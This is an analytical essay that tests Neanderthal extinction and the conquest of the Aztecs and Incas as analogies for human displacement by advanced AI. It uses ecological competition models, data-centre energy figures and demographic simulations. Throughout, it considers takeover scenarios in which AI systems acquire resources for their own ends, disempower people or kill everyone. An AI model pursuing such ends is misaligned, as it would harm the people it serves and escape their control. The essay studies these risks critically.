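# Human species replacement and the conquest of the Americas as analogies for advanced AI

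## The cases and the argument that AI could repeat them

Several human populations have lost their land or independence, or died out, after a new population arrived. The Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, but they vanished about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) spread into their territory. In the sixteenth century, Spanish expeditions brought down the Aztec and Inca empires and began a much longer conquest of the Maya. Some people who warn about artificial intelligence treat these events as precedents. They argue that AI may surpass humans in ability, and that humans may then fare as the Neanderthals or the Aztecs did.

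The cases all involve displacement, in which one population loses its land, resources or control to another, whether or not it dies out. They have much less in common in how the displacement happened.

### The cases in outline

Neanderthals were hominins, members of the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees. *Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa around 300,000 years ago and had settled permanently in Europe by about 45,000 years ago. Neanderthals were extinct about five thousand years later. Researchers still disagree about how much of their extinction was due to competition and how much to their small population, interbreeding and chance.

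The Aztecs, or Mexica, founded their capital, Tenochtitlan, on the site of today's Mexico City in 1325, according to EBSCO's *Aztec*. In the early 1400s they formed the Triple Alliance with two neighbouring cities and built an empire across central Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast in 1519. The final assault on Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, and the city fell that August. By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, according to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. An account of the invasion survives in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and Lockhart translates it into English in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 38*.

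The Inca empire, in the Andes, was larger still. Francisco Pizarro reached it in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, that November and executed him the next year, though an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

Many Maya cities in the southern lowlands emptied in the ninth century, more than six hundred years before the Spanish arrived. No outside population took over the land, so that collapse was not a displacement. The Maya had no single empire for the Spanish to capture. The Spanish conquest began in the 1520s and ended only in 1697, with the fall of Nojpetén, an island capital in what is now Guatemala.

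### Who makes the comparison

The best-known version of the argument is the "gorilla problem" of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. As Campanella (2024) retells it, about ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas produced, by pure chance, the lineage that led to humans. Humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, while gorillas stayed roughly as they were and ended up on the margins. A writer for Information Matters, who credits the idea to Russell, points to the mountain gorillas, whose survival depends on what people decide. They almost died out in the 1980s and now number around 1,000 thanks to conservation.

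In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell made the same point about chimpanzees. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but still "survive only because we deign to allow it".

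In February 2023, soon after Microsoft released a chatbot that sent hostile messages to some users, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published *I am Bing, and I am evil* in The Intrinsic Perspective. He compared the companies building AI to "a tribe of Neanderthals happily inviting Homo sapiens into their camp". Hoel wrote that nine human species existed 300,000 years ago, that all but one are dead, and that "we likely murdered the lot", though he allowed that there may have been no war and that *Homo sapiens* may just have hunted better while the others dwindled. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the *Guardian* that same year that smarter species have often wiped out other species, and that people should expect the same fate if they become the less intelligent species.

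Other speakers use comparisons to argue that people cannot predict how a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) would kill them. An online critic credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with a comparison to colonial conquest, "guns against sticks", but in an interview transcribed by Singju Post, Yampolskiy gives squirrels as his usual example. Squirrels know nothing of guns or traps, so they could not say how people might kill them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same argument with the Aztecs in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An Aztec warrior would not have understood a Spanish gun, "a stick where they point it at you and you die", as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*.

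Both passages give a fair reason why nobody can describe in advance how a far stronger opponent would win, but they give no reason to think it would attack. People could probably kill every squirrel, for example, but have not tried to.

The physicist Stephen Hawking also drew on the conquest of the Americas, but to warn about aliens. In a television documentary in April 2010, he said a visit from extraterrestrials would go much as Columbus's landing had, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (Heussner, 2010, *Stephen Hawking*). He had been making such statements for years, and Khan (2010), in *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*, cites an essay of his from 1996. His warnings about aliens are easy to confuse with his separate warnings about AI, over which Russell defends him against a charge of Luddism.

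### The argument in premises

Behind the statements that do predict an outcome there is a short argument:

1. A more capable population arrived among a less capable one.
2. Its greater capability caused the displacement of the less capable one.
3. AI will be more capable than people.
4. So people risk displacement by AI.

Premise 3 is a forecast about technology, so the histories of the Neanderthals and Incas are not evidence for or against it. Premise 1 is less secure than it looks because "capable" means something different in each case. People surpass gorillas in intelligence. The Spanish conquistadors were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, but they had steel, gunpowder, horses and ocean-going ships, and many of them were resistant to smallpox. Researchers dispute what advantage, if any, *Homo sapiens* had over the Neanderthals. An AI could be far ahead of people in one of these respects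 and not in another. Russell dismisses as too weak to need refuting the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The argument is a poor reason to be calm about machines with general abilities, but it does show that being better at something is not enough, and that "more capable" must mean the same thing in premises 1 and 3 for the conclusion to follow.

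The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim that greater capability was the cause. Suppose the Incas had lost to smallpox alone, and Pizarro's men had walked in afterwards. The Spanish would still have had better weapons, and AI might still come to surpass people, but the Inca case would not support the conclusion, because a virus would have done the damage. An AI might make a virus, and Hoel does mention AI-generated pathogens, but that would be a deliberate attack with a weapon, unlike the smallpox of the 1520s.

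Yet premise 2 is the one people most often assert without argument. In the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of Yudkowsky and Soares, which Johnson quotes, "our intelligence advantage let us replace chimps and other dumber animals", and so AI may eventually replace people. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking stated the premise as a law that a group with swords always loses to a group with guns. One counterexample is the battle of Isandlwana in January 1879, where a Zulu army with mostly spears and shields destroyed a British force that had rifles and artillery, although the British won the war within the year. James Miller's *Cortes, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* describes the Spanish technical edge in Mexico as significant but not overwhelming, and attributes much of the Spanish success to alliances.

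The premise can also become more certain as writers retell the story. Hoel was openly unsure what had given *Homo sapiens* the advantage, and suggested it was "some small difference", perhaps slightly greater intelligence or cultural practices that helped in war. In Coyne's retelling a few months later, *Homo sapiens* won through superior cunning, tools, technology and social organisation. Coyne also explicitly casts AI as *Homo sapiens* and living people as the Neanderthals, and notes how closely the plot follows old stories of colonialism and alien invasion. The cause hardly mattered to Hoel, since the Neanderthals are dead whatever killed them, but it is the most important part of the story for a prediction about AI. A small mental edge, a better way of hunting and a run of bad winters would each leave the same remains, and only some of these causes have a counterpart in AI.

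### How to test an analogy

Johnson reports that the philosopher William MacAskill called the parables and analogies in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "a distraction, and a poor substitute for arguments". An analogy can be an argument, but only if it meets conditions that philosophers of science have worked out.

An argument by analogy uses a known source case to draw a conclusion about an unknown target case. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the cases. For example, Neanderthals faced a newcomer, and so do people today. Vertical relations are causal connections between features within a single case. For example, the Neanderthals went hungry because the newcomers ate the same game. Likenesses support a prediction only if they include the features that produced the result. Paul Bartha made this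 requirement more explicit in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Someone who offers an analogy must state the connection that held in the source case, give some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and check that no important difference would block it.

Russell's article contains a good example of the test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both problems sound remote and a little absurd, but the comparison fails. The worry about Mars is absurd because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas, as Russell points out, people are already putting huge resources into more capable AI.

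Hoel's campfire analogy fails in much the same way. AI companies are inviting in their possible rivals, but nobody knows whether any Neanderthal did, and no serious account of the Neanderthals' disappearance depends on it. Hoel has taken a feature of AI development and read it back into the Neanderthal case, which makes the comparison vivid but does not strengthen it.

Competition for food is a better candidate, because it could have caused a population to dwindle. For the same cause to affect people, AI systems would have to need something that people need and be better at getting it. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that there is room for both because people need oxygen and organic food and machines do not. Bacteria likewise persisted when animals and plants evolved, and some found new places to live in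 animals' guts. But the piece also imagines two AI-run states in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may take over the first, and may eventually dispense with its own people too. In this scenario, the machines compete with each other rather than with people for food, and supporting people uses resources that would help them compete. Whether this repeats what happened to the Neanderthals depends on how precisely the cause is described, which a defender of the analogy would have to specify.

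### Extinction, absorption and subjugation

Displacement has had more than one result, and even a sound analogy predicts only the result in its source case. The displaced population may go extinct, leaving no descendants; be absorbed, so that its only descendants live within the other population; or be subjugated, surviving under the other's rule.

By these definitions, the Neanderthals barely count as a case of absorption. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, but no separate Neanderthal population remains, which is what "Neanderthal extinction" usually means. The Aztecs, Incas and Maya were subjugated, and an enormous number of them died. More than a million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, and millions more in the Andes, Mexico and Central America speak Quechua or a Mayan language.

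So someone who says that people will go the way of the Neanderthals is predicting extinction, with at most some trace of people left in whatever comes next, while someone who names the Incas is predicting that a great many people will survive but will not run the world. The second outcome is disempowerment, the lasting loss of people's ability to shape their own future, with or without deaths. Evidence for one outcome can be evidence against the other. If AI systems had a use for human labour, as the Spanish did for Inca labour, that would be a reason to expect subjugation and to doubt extinction.

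The gorilla problem is closer to the Inca prediction. Campanella writes that AI could "marginalize" humanity, and gorillas, though endangered, are alive. Hoel has made both predictions. In a podcast interview that Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) quotes, he compared humanity to the wildlife next door, which people may like but will still cover with a parking lot. Those animals lose their habitat to people who bear them no malice, and their species usually survives elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone on Earth, which Spain did not do to the Aztecs. This doesn't make them inconsistent, because they use the Aztec warrior only to show that the weaker side cannot foresee the weapon. But a reader who took the passage as a forecast would expect a milder outcome than the one in the book's title.

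## Competition for the same resources

Two populations that live on the same limited resources keep each other's numbers down. If one uses those resources more effectively, the other can disappear, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. This can happen without fighting and without either side knowing about it.

### How one population excludes another

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra separately worked out the equations that ecologists still use for competition. The starting point is a single population. An environment can sustain only so many people living in a given way, and that maximum is its carrying capacity, K. If N is the number alive now, and r is the rate at which they would multiply with food to spare, the population changes at the rate

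dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/K)

When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly its full rate. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. Above K, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

Now a second population arrives and eats some of the same food. The competition coefficient, b, measures the overlap. At b = 1, an extra newcomer crowds the residents exactly as much as an extra resident would, and at b = 0 the newcomers take nothing the residents use. With the residents as population 1 and the newcomers as population 2, the equations become

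dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + bN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂)

Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) build on this form in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* and also let b differ in the two directions.

Suppose the residents have a carrying capacity of 1,000 and the newcomers, who get a little more out of the same land, have one of 1,200. If b = 1, whether each group grows depends only on the total population. The residents grow while the total is below 1,000, and the newcomers grow while it is below 1,200. Once the total passes 1,000, the residents shrink while the newcomers keep growing and replace them, until there are 1,200 newcomers and no residents. A smaller advantage would produce the same result more slowly. The growth rates affect how long this takes, but not which group survives.

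If b = 0.7, some of what each population eats is out of the other's reach, and both persist. Their numbers settle where both brackets are zero:

N₁ = (K₁ − bK₂)/(1 − b²) = (1,000 − 840)/0.51 ≈ 314

N₂ = (K₂ − bK₁)/(1 − b²) = (1,200 − 700)/0.51 ≈ 980

The same formulas give the results for other overlaps:

| Overlap (b) | Residents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 533 | 933 |
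| 0.7 | 314 | 980 |
| 0.8 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 0.84 or more | 0 | 1,200 |

The residents can suffer heavy losses even when the groups coexist. At an overlap of 0.7, no group goes extinct, but the residents lose more than two-thirds of their population.

The residents disappear once b exceeds K₁/K₂, here 0.83. A newcomer with ten times the residents' carrying capacity needs an overlap of just over 0.1 to exclude them. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, a genetic study of the spread of farming in Europe, estimates that the overlap between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers was about 20% and that the farmers were roughly five times as numerous. If their carrying capacities differed by the same factor, the hunter-gatherers were at the threshold of exclusion, even though they had four-fifths of their resources to themselves.

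The condition can also be written as bK₂ > K₁, which means that the residents die out if a full population of newcomers would use up everything the residents live on. This form is easier to apply to AI because nobody knows what would count as one AI.

### How a small group can win

The example assumes that the newcomers have a higher carrying capacity. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) proposed that culture could produce such an advantage even if the two populations were equally intelligent. In their model, each population has a culture level, which could represent the number or sophistication of its tools, and a higher level raises its carrying capacity. Larger populations also produce more innovations, so a growing population tends to improve its culture, which lets it grow further, while a small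 population may never enter this cycle.

In one simulation from the 2018 model by Wakano and colleagues, a population has a carrying capacity of 20, in arbitrary units of density, which rises to 50 if at least 11 individuals are skilled. People learn and lose skills at rates that leave half the population skilled. A population of 20 therefore has only 10 skilled members and stays at 20 indefinitely, while one that exceeds 22 has at least 11 and grows to 50. Two peoples with identical minds could thus end up in very different conditions because of an accident in their past.

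The 2016 model by Gilpin and colleagues explains how a small group could overcome a larger one. In the model, a population's carrying capacity depends on its level of culture, and a small band can bring its culture with it. If the band multiplies faster than its culture declines, it reaches the large population that its skills can support and crowds out the residents. If it loses its skills first, it has no advantage over them. Gilpin and colleagues therefore found exclusion more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes.

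The newcomers still need a minimum number to succeed, but according to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, that minimum falls as their cultural advantage increases. It falls further if culture increases their competitive strength (b) as well as the population their environment can support (K), and each gain then makes the next one easier.

The later model adds geography. A first wave of modern humans spreads into Neanderthal territory, where both populations live at low density. A denser second wave may follow, driven by the modern humans' cultural advantage. With carrying capacities of 20 and 50, the second wave eliminates the Neanderthals if the overlap is above 0.4 and leaves a remnant if it is lower. If the skill threshold is too high, the second wave reverses and the two populations continue to coexist.

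These models show that the cultural explanation is coherent, but not that it is true. Wakano and colleagues concede that it may be "special pleading" to start all modern humans in the high state and all Neanderthals in the low one. They also leave out interbreeding, which certainly happened.

Still, the result matters for the claim that greater intelligence displaces a rival. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) points out that brain size was essentially the same in the two populations, and the model requires no mental difference. In the model, one population displaces the other because its know-how supports more people, who then add to that know-how. AI could have this kind of advantage without being smarter than people in every way. It might even be able to start smaller than a human band could, because copied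 software does not lose its skills.

### The evidence from Europe

Competition could have ended the Neanderthals only if they and *Homo sapiens* lived on much the same resources and *Homo sapiens* got more out of those resources. Archaeologists investigate whether their resources overlapped by comparing the places where each population left its tools.

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined dated sites with simulations of the ancient climate, and used a computer program to infer the conditions in which Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* could each live. It covered three periods: a mostly mild one that ended about 40,200 years ago, a cold one that lasted until 38,600 years ago, and another mild one that lasted until 36,500 years ago. In the first two, both populations could have lived in much the same places, except that southern Iberia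 suited only the Neanderthals. In the third, the Neanderthals held on only near the Mediterranean, while *Homo sapiens* spread across most of central and southern Europe.

Banks and colleagues tested whether climate had caused the Neanderthals' retreat. They identified the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the cold period and mapped where those conditions occurred in the milder period that followed. The suitable area had grown, but Neanderthals were using only a small part of it. Because *Homo sapiens* was expanding at the same time, the researchers concluded that competition had caused the retreat.

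The inference is reasonable, but it depends on nine Neanderthal sites from the cold period and five from the last period. Banks and colleagues say their model of the cold period predicts the later sites better than chance, but their table gives p-values between 0.06 and 0.14 for that test, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also acknowledge that radiocarbon dates of this age tend to come out too young, and a wrong date can put a site in the wrong climate period.

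Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, also modelled suitable habitat. They agree that climate alone did not wipe out the Neanderthals, because good habitat for both populations lasted throughout. But they found that the two preferred subtly different habitats, which would have limited the effect of any contact, so they doubt that competition for resources was the primary cause. Reporting on the study, ScienceAlert put the overlap between the two populations' regions at no more than 5% at any time.

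That figure is a share of land, so it does not translate into a b of 0.05. Where Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* shared a valley, they may have hunted the same deer. Preferences are also hard to infer from remains, because a region that Neanderthals had already lost to newcomers could look like one they had never favoured. Burke and colleagues see a larger role for *Homo sapiens* in western Europe, where the overlap reached into the core regions. In southeastern Europe, Neanderthal groups had only weak links with each other, which left them more vulnerable to bad luck and absorption.

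Food gives a more direct test of competition than habitat. In *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023), Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues divided Europe into 16 regions and estimated when Neanderthal tools ended and *Homo sapiens* tools began in each. They then simulated plant growth to estimate how many plant-eating animals each region could support. The two populations overlapped for longer where there was more small and medium-sized game (up to 300 kilograms). They suggest that plentiful game eased competition and slowed the exclusion of Neanderthals, but stress that a correlation does not establish a cause.

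In four of the regions (the Carpathians, the Mediterranean Balkans, Spain's northern plateau and Britain), the study's data show Neanderthal tools disappearing before the first *Homo sapiens* tools appear. Plant growth there was 27% lower on average than in the regions where the two overlapped, and it varied more. If the dates are right, competition cannot have caused the Neanderthals to die out there, unless *Homo sapiens* had arrived earlier and left no trace in the data.

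*Homo sapiens* may have replaced Neanderthals because it was better at getting food. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, the climate physicist Axel Timmermann (2020) simulated both populations as they moved through Ice Age Eurasia, ate the same food and occasionally interbred. He switched climate shocks, interbreeding and competition on and off and compared the results with the archaeological and genetic record. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but he got a realistic extinction only when he made *Homo sapiens* considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

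Timmermann's simulation does not identify the source of that advantage. His institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, lists better hunting, resistance to disease and higher fertility as possibilities, which are very different precedents for AI. The simulation also assumes the shared diet, so it cannot settle the dispute between Banks and Burke. *Modeling the role of fire and cooking* examines a more specific advantage, the difference in the two populations' energy needs. Neanderthals probably needed more food per head, so the same herd would have fed fewer of them, and under the paper's version of the Lotka-Volterra equations they were likely to die out in the long run.

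Competition is therefore a plausible cause in western Europe, but a weak one where the Neanderthals had disappeared before modern humans arrived. Migration and chance could also explain the replacement. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) got the same outcome from repeated migration and chance, with neither group having an advantage. Feldman had also co-written the culture model a year earlier.

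### What AI and people would compete for

AI systems do not eat, so any competition with people would have to be over other resources. Data centres need electricity, land, materials for chips and power lines, and often water for cooling. Electricity is the easiest of these to measure.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of world demand, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would be 3% of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today.

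The overlap is thus small but growing quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to the trade publication Enlit. Total consumption has risen even though the energy needed for each AI task has been falling by a factor of ten or more a year. Similarly, if the Neanderthals' rivals did need less food per head, growth in their numbers could still have left no more food for the Neanderthals.

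The pressure on electricity supplies is also much greater in some places than world averages suggest. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in United States electricity demand up to 2030. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand. Developers often propose more than they build, so that figure should not be read as a forecast.

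None of this is yet competition between AI and people in the sense of the equations. A data centre, like an aluminium smelter, uses electricity for work that people pay for, so a family whose bills go up because of it is losing out to other people. This would become competition between two populations if AI systems acquired resources for their own purposes.

AI also still depends on people to build its power stations and make its chips. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) gives a parallel in trees and birds. Trees compete with each other for space and light, but the number of birds a place can support depends on how many trees it has. At present AI is in the position of the birds, and an AI that got rid of people would be destroying what it depends on. This dependence would protect people only until machines could do the building themselves.

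Data centres would have to use far more electricity before the land needed to generate it threatened people's food. A solar farm produces perhaps 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the year. The 950 terawatt-hours that data centres are forecast to use in 2030 would therefore take about 11,000 square kilometres of solar farms, roughly the area of Jamaica and less than a thousandth of the world's cropland. A thousand times as much electricity would need an area comparable to most of that cropland. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* expects data centres' consumption to grow by around 15% a year until 2030. If it somehow kept growing at that rate, it would increase a thousandfold in about fifty years. A superintelligence that could build its own factories might reach that level much sooner.

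Much of the overlap is avoidable. Solar farms can go in deserts, and perhaps one day in orbit. Operators can cool computers with air or recirculated water, though this may take more electricity or cost more. Most metals are recyclable. If the newcomers were hunting the game that Neanderthals lived on, the Neanderthals had no similar way to avoid the competition. But avoiding the overlap usually takes more money or energy, and whoever is building has to be willing to accept that.

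### Whether growth makes room for both

An optimist can object that the equations treat carrying capacity as fixed. Ice Age hunters had to wait for the herds to return, but people today can build power stations and raise crop yields. AI may help them do both much faster. If resources grow each year, a newcomer can take a great deal without leaving anyone worse off.

Growth can offset the residents' losses, but only if it is large and they get enough of it. If both carrying capacities double in the earlier example with an overlap of 0.7, the residents settle at 627 instead of 314, still well below the 1,000 they had before the newcomers arrived. Both capacities would have to more than triple to bring the residents back to 1,000. With complete overlap, no amount of shared growth saves them, because the newcomers keep their advantage and eventually fill all the available space.

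Growth that mostly benefits the newcomers can leave the residents worse off even when the overlap is tiny. If the residents' capacity stays at 1,000, the newcomers' rises to 12,000, and b is only 0.05, the residents end up at about 400. The small share of electricity that data centres use today is therefore limited comfort, because the effect depends on the overlap multiplied by the newcomer's eventual size, and nobody knows how large an AI economy could become.

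The optimist's better argument is that people lose nothing as long as supply stays ahead of the newcomers' demand. Whether it does depends on how fast that demand grows. Human populations take generations to fill a continent, which gives residents time to find new resources. Data centres can expand much faster, and in 2025 their electricity use grew more than five times as fast as total electricity use. Investors are paying for this expansion because they expect returns. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026. If better AI earns more money, and that money buys more computing power to improve AI, the process resembles the feedback between culture and population in Gilpin's model. For now, though, investors can stop paying and governments can refuse permits, while the Neanderthals had no comparable control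 over the newcomers' growth.

The equations also have no term for ownership. If people reserved enough farmland, water and electricity for themselves, AI could expand elsewhere without reducing the number of people the world can support, for as long as people could enforce their claim.

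## Small numbers, chance and interbreeding

A small population can die out after a few bad years or a shortage of births, or it can interbreed with a larger one until no separate group is left. Neither requires the other population to be cleverer or better equipped. If the Neanderthals disappeared this way, the greater ability of *Homo sapiens* was not the cause, and their disappearance does not support the claim that more capable AI will displace people.

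### Replacement by chance

Kolodny and Feldman started their model with bands of hunter-gatherers that were all equally good at surviving. *Homo sapiens* filled Africa, and Neanderthals filled Europe and the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. At each step, one random band died out and a copy of another random band took over its territory. Every ten steps or so, a band from Africa arrived in Europe and was included in the random choice of replacement. If picked, it settled on the empty territory. Otherwise, it died out.

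From then on, the numbers of both species in Europe rose and fell by chance. Whenever *Homo sapiens* died out there, more bands came from Africa and it could start again, but nobody could replace the Neanderthals once they were gone. With migration in only one direction, the Neanderthals always died out eventually, however rare the migrants were.

The number of bands determines how long this takes. If Europe has N territories, an arriving band has about a 1/N chance of getting one, and then about a 1/N chance that its descendants will eventually hold them all. With 100 territories, only about one arriving band in 10,000 has descendants who take over all of them. The number of steps before the Neanderthals are gone therefore grows with the square of N, so doubling the number of bands quadruples the number of steps.

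Replacement by chance alone is slow, so the real replacement might have been too quick for the model to explain. To test this, Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two populations overlapped for 12,000 years. They ran 500 simulations for each population size and counted how often the average territory changed hands while each side held at least a tenth of Europe. If 5,000 people lived there in bands of 50, the data rule out chance alone only if a territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. That is a 5% probability per generation. Recorded rates for traditional societies, most of them settled farmers, range from 2% to 30%.

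This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The overlap in Europe may have been closer to 5,000 years, in which case each territory would have had to change hands about every 200 years. The number of groups matters even more. Kolodny and Feldman assumed groups of 500 in a population of 50,000, which again makes 100 groups. If those people lived in groups of 50, there would have been 1,000 groups, and each territory would have had to change hands about every 50 years even with the longer overlap, which is well above the recorded rates.

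The two species in the model are also equal only in ability, since *Homo sapiens* has a reserve population in Africa and the Neanderthals have none. Kolodny and Feldman also ran a version with migration in both directions. If Africa has ten times as many bands and every band is equally likely to migrate, *Homo sapiens* is somewhat under a hundred times as likely as the Neanderthals to end up with Europe. Even when Neanderthal bands migrated ten times as readily, so that equal numbers moved each way, the Neanderthals won only about one run in ten. Small differences in ability hardly affect this. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that chance could have outweighed an advantage of perhaps as much as 1% if the groups that met numbered only hundreds or thousands, so the Neanderthals could have been slightly better at living in Europe and still have disappeared.

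The model does not explain why Africa had more people. The reason may have been more habitable land, or it may have been the kind of know-how in Gilpin's model, which would make ability part of the cause after all.

### Too few to last

In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the Neanderthals lose their land to *Homo sapiens*. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) left *Homo sapiens* out and asked whether the Neanderthals could have died out by themselves.

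There were never many Neanderthals. Estimates of their total number range from 5,000 to 70,000, and their DNA suggests an effective population (roughly, the number who have children) of 3,000 to 3,900 from about 400,000 years ago until shortly before they died out. Populations this small are at risk of extinction for several reasons. Relatives are more likely to mate, and their children are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Births may also fall when people are thinly spread (an Allee effect), because it is harder to find a partner, hunt together or share the care of children. And a run of early deaths, or of baby boys, can wipe out a small group, whereas in a large one such chance events mostly cancel out.

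Vaesen and colleagues gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, which made them as capable as living people. They then simulated 10,000 years in VORTEX, a program that conservationists use to estimate a species' risk of extinction. At the rates of harmful genes that people carry today, inbreeding threatened only populations that started with about 50 members. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of that size, the species would have died out only if all hundred bands did, and a single band died out in about one run in ten.

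The DNA of late Neanderthals also counts against inbreeding as an explanation for their extinction. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, studied 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France and sequenced in detail the genome of one who lived about 45,000 years ago. They found no sign of recent inbreeding in that genome. They also found that harmful mutations had not built up over time, as they have in some other species on the way to extinction. A Neanderthal woman from the Altai mountains in Siberia did have parents as closely related as half-siblings, but she lived about 120,000 years ago, at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range.

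The Allee effect did far more damage in the simulations. Vaesen and colleagues expressed it as

E = p₀ × N/(N + A)

E is the share of women who give birth in a given year, p₀ is what that share would be in a large population, N is the number of people, and A is the strength of the effect. They set p₀ at 0.33, or one birth per woman every three years. A population that started with 1,000 people died out in all ten of their runs once A reached 301. At that strength, the share of women giving birth is

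E = 0.33 × 1,000/1,301 ≈ 0.25

That is one birth every four years instead of every three. The drop is enough because hunter-gatherer populations have little to spare. Without an Allee effect, the simulated population grew by about 0.8% a year, or roughly a quarter in a generation, so losing a quarter of its births turns growth into a slow decline. The decline then speeds up, because a smaller N lowers E further. With A still at 301, the formula gives:

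| People | Share of women giving birth each year | Years between births |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 4.9 |
| 250 | 0.15 | 6.7 |

Chance can then be enough to cause extinction. At A = 200, where each woman in a population of 1,000 gives birth every 3.6 years on average, at least one of the ten simulated populations still died out.

Vaesen and colleagues point out that a four-year gap between births is ordinary, since the average among recent hunter-gatherers ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years. The Neanderthals could easily have had such a gap, though this doesn't show that they did. Nobody has measured A for any human population. Peoples with four-year gaps have survived, presumably because fewer of their children die or their women have children for longer. The safest conclusion is that a modest change can be enough to drive a small, thinly spread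 population extinct.

The theory also has a problem with timing. If small numbers were so dangerous, the Neanderthals should not have lasted 400,000 years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a scattered population dies out only when bad luck hits all its parts together, which may take a very long time. But if the extinction was equally likely at any point in those 400,000 years, there was only about a 1 in 80 chance that it would come within 5,000 years of *Homo sapiens* settling in Europe. Their other suggestion, that bands of *Homo sapiens* settled between Neanderthal bands and cut them off from each other, fits the timing better. Each isolated group would then have had fewer partners to choose from and nobody to replace its losses, even if *Homo sapiens* never took its food.

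### Whether small numbers are a separate cause

An explanation that includes newcomers is not purely about numbers, and the philosophers Currie and Meneganzin (2022) argue in *Not by demography alone* that no explanation of the extinction could be. They count something as part of an explanation only if changing it would have changed the outcome. The Neanderthals' small numbers meet that standard, since a larger and better-connected population might have lasted longer. But in a real extinction, those numbers could not have been different with everything else unchanged, because the climate, the food supply or the neighbours keep bands small and far apart. Extinction is itself a change in numbers, so an account that mentions only numbers risks describing what happened without explaining it.

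Currie and Meneganzin also object to treating "demographic" as if it meant "neutral", that is, without any difference in ability. A population can be small because its members are worse at finding food. Their objection is convincing about what caused this particular extinction. But the models still show that a population's disappearance is not enough to prove it inferior, so the objection does less to weaken them as a warning against that common inference.

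Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, compared mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, from 59 Neanderthals. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Around the same time, during a cold, dry period, archaeological sites become scarcer and are densest in southern France. Neanderthals probably retreated to a refuge there and later spread out again across Europe. Their numbers fell sharply again from about 44,500 years ago, reaching a low about 42,000 years ago, and this time they did not recover.

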